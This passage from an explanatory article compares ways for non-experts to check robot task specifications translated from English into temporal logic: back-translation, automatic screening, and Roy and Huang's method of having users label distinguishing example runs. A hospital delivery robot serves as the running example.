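One of Wang and colleagues' own examples shows how thin the difference can be. The instruction, with p and q for its two propositions, is that q must hold if p does, and that "this scenario has to always hold" during a window of 3 to 12 time units. These are the two formulas:

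| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | G[3,12](p → q) | Between 3 and 12 time units from now, q holds whenever p does |
| Reference | G(p → G[3,12] q) | Whenever p holds, q must hold from 3 to 12 time units later |

The program rejects the translation, and Wang and colleagues count this as a success. But "this scenario" could easily refer to the whole rule that q follows from p, in which case the translation is at least as natural as the reference. A user would have to say which reading they meant, but the benchmark doesn't include users.

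ConformalNL2LTL, a 2025 system by Sundarsingh and colleagues, guarantees a chosen success rate over all sentences, so it can't meet its target by refusing to translate. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the system builds a formula by answering a series of questions, and when it is uncertain of an answer, it asks a stronger model or the user.

A question about one part of the order would usually help the nurse more than a message that the robot couldn't understand it. Both systems use conformal prediction, the statistical method behind the cut-off rule, so both need examples that resemble what people will say later and have known answers. Neither system would stop to ask about a mistake if the translator made it with complete confidence and it looked like the translator's correct answers.

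### Judging runs instead of formulas

Nurses can usually say whether they would be happy with something the robot did, even though they can't say whether a formula is right. In 2021, Greenman and colleagues asked students whether particular runs satisfied a formula, and 64 of the 513 answers, or about 12 percent, showed a misconception. Those students still had to read a formula, which a person judging a run against their own wishes doesn't have to do.

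A few arbitrary runs are weak evidence that a formula is right, though. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a run in which p holds at each of three moments. That run fits "always p", "eventually p" and "p for the first three moments". If the hospital robot stays out of the theatre corridor in every run that the nurse sees, her approval doesn't show whether the formula forbids the corridor or the robot just had no reason to go there.

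Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, choose the runs so that each answer rules something out. They use a version of LTL for runs that end, and their program works like this:

1. The user labels a few initial runs as acceptable or not.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with these labels. The smallest one becomes its current guess.
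3. It picks a rival from the list and searches for a run that one formula accepts and the other rejects. If there is no such run, the two are equivalent, and it drops the rival without asking anything.
4. The user labels the run. The program removes every formula that disagrees, and if its guess was among them, the rival becomes the new guess.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it can't tell any remaining formula from its guess.

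In Roy and Huang's example, a service robot picks things up and delivers them. With p for a pickup and e for a delivery, the user wants G(p → X(¬p U e)). After every pickup, a delivery must follow at a later moment, with no other pickup in between. The user has no idea how to write this, but can judge runs such as these:

| Run | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup, then delivery | Acceptable | |
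| Pickup and delivery at the same moment | Unacceptable | The delivery has to come afterwards |
| Pickup, another pickup, then delivery | Unacceptable | The robot took a second object before delivering the first |

After the first two runs, the program asks the user whether anything required is missing. The user says that an object should be delivered after a pickup. This becomes the hint G(p → F e), and the program searches the formulas that fit it first. It later guesses G(p → F X e), which allows any number of pickups before a delivery. The third run in the table separates this formula from the correct one. The program finds the correct formula after 16 labelled runs, including the first two, compared with 20 without the hint.

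The third run is the most interesting because the user didn't mention a second pickup in the hint. A translator could have turned the hint into a formula perfectly, and a back-translation would have matched what the user said. The missing condition came up only because the program had another candidate formula that included it.

The nurse would likewise need to judge only one run to settle how long her corridor ban lasts. The program could show her a run in which the robot delivers the medicine at second 200 and drives through the theatre corridor at second 250, and she would say whether that is acceptable.

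This way of asking also avoids part of the problem that Siu and colleagues found, which is that people tend to approve a specification when they see only one. They recommend showing people several specifications and asking which is right, and they suggest showing example runs as well. In Roy and Huang's method, a person who approves a run doesn't automatically approve the program's guess, because the run may violate the guessed formula.

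### How many runs does it take?

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 formulas. For 20 of them, the program's questions could cover any sequence of events. The other 16 concerned simulated environments, such as an office, a taxi and small mazes with a locked door, and the questions could cover only runs that were possible there. When the program compared its guess with every other candidate formula, in all 180 trials it found a formula that was equivalent to the right one or at least gave the same result on every possible run.

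On average, the user labeled 16.2 runs in the first group and 12.5 in the second, including an initial sample of ten. Possible runs require fewer questions because some formulas differ only on runs that can't happen. In the taxi environment, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them" are interchangeable, since the taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up.

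When hints were right, using them to exclude formulas reduced the number of labelled runs by at most 16 percent. When the program excluded formulas based on wrong hints, it found the right formula in only 54 to 74 percent of trials. Wrong hints did not lower its success rate if it used them only to choose which formulas to compare first. A hospital system should probably use a nurse's explanation to decide which runs to ask about first, not to exclude formulas.

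The comparison with every rival is essential. A faster version of the program, which stopped once it could find no useful question among the three top-ranked rivals, often settled on a wrong formula. When it could ask about any sequence of events, this happened 44 times, and testing the result on up to 60 random runs exposed every failure. In the simulated environments it happened 135 times, and 300 random runs exposed only 21 of the failures. The formulas that escaped detection disagreed with the right one on at most 0.2 percent of runs. Random testing can miss errors this rare. If a formula agrees with the user on P random runs, one can be 95 percent confident only that it is wrong on no more than about 3/P of such runs, which is 1 percent after 300 runs.

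Watching a robot behave well for a few weeks is the same kind of test. If a formula fails only when an alarm goes off during a delivery, hundreds of ordinary deliveries won't reveal the failure.

### What the experiment takes for granted

In Roy and Huang's tests, a program rather than a person labelled every run, using the right formula, so the labels contained no mistakes. Real users will make mistakes, and a single wrong label permanently removes the right formula from the list. If a nurse mislabels 2 percent of runs, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28 percent. Roy and Huang list human users and unreliable labels as future work.

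The program can only pick the right formula if it is on the list of candidates. In the tests, the program was given the formula's size to within one symbol. The largest formulas had seven symbols, counting a negated proposition as one, and for these the program generated up to 5.1 million candidates in about ten seconds. Allowing one more symbol in a trial run produced 31.4 million candidates and took 70 seconds. F d ∧ G ¬c has five symbols and would be easy to generate. An order with four or five clauses would produce too many candidates unless the program could handle each clause separately. The method also doesn't measure time, so it can learn that a delivery must come after a pickup but not that it must come within five minutes.

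Another approach starts from a short list of likely formulas. In 2020, Gavran and colleagues built a system that proposes candidates from a description and one example run, then asks the user about behaviour that distinguishes them. Roy and Huang note that such a list may leave out the formula the user wants. Suppose every candidate for the nurse's order contains F[0,300] d. The formulas may differ about the corridor, but they all let the robot carry the medicine into room 4 and leave with it, so showing her that run would not help the program choose between them.

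Labelling sixteen runs, like answering ClarifySTL's questions, also suits a standing rule better than an urgent delivery.

### Which check catches the most?

For a user without training in logic, the checks rank roughly as follows, starting with the one that can catch the most.

| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging runs on which formulas disagree | Wrong operators and scopes, and conditions that the speaker never mentioned | Mistakes that every candidate formula shares |
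| Reading a back-translation | Wrong operators, wrong numbers and missing clauses | Ambiguous English, and consequences that the reader doesn't think of |
| Automatic screening with both scores | Unstable translations and some consistent misreadings | Anything that the sentence leaves out |
| Repeated translation alone | Unstable translations | Consistent misreadings |
| Reading the formula | Very little | Most mistakes |

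The checks are ranked by what each could catch if it worked well, but the evidence for the top two is thinner than for the bottom one. People have used back-translation, but nobody has reported how many wrong formulas they accepted. The method that uses runs has been tested only with a simulated user.

The checks also take different amounts of attention, so it makes sense to combine them. A hospital could screen every order automatically, show the nurse a back-translation when the score is suspicious, and save the runs for standing rules and for orders with two likely readings. A back-translation also makes a wrong number easy to spot, such as 30 seconds instead of 300.

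Some errors would pass all of these checks. If the software has tied c to the lecture corridor by mistake, c will still appear as "the theatre corridor" in the formula, the back-translation and the list of events in each run. The nurse could notice the error only if the system showed the run on a map or filmed it in the real building.

A formula also can't refer to anything that the robot has no proposition for. Suppose the medicine must stay upright, and the robot has no way to represent this. Two runs that differ only in whether the bottle tips over then produce the same trace. Every formula accepts both or rejects both, so no program will ask the nurse to choose between them.

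Sometimes the nurse herself is mistaken. If she doesn't know that the patient has moved to room 6, she will approve the back-translation and every run that ends in room 4.
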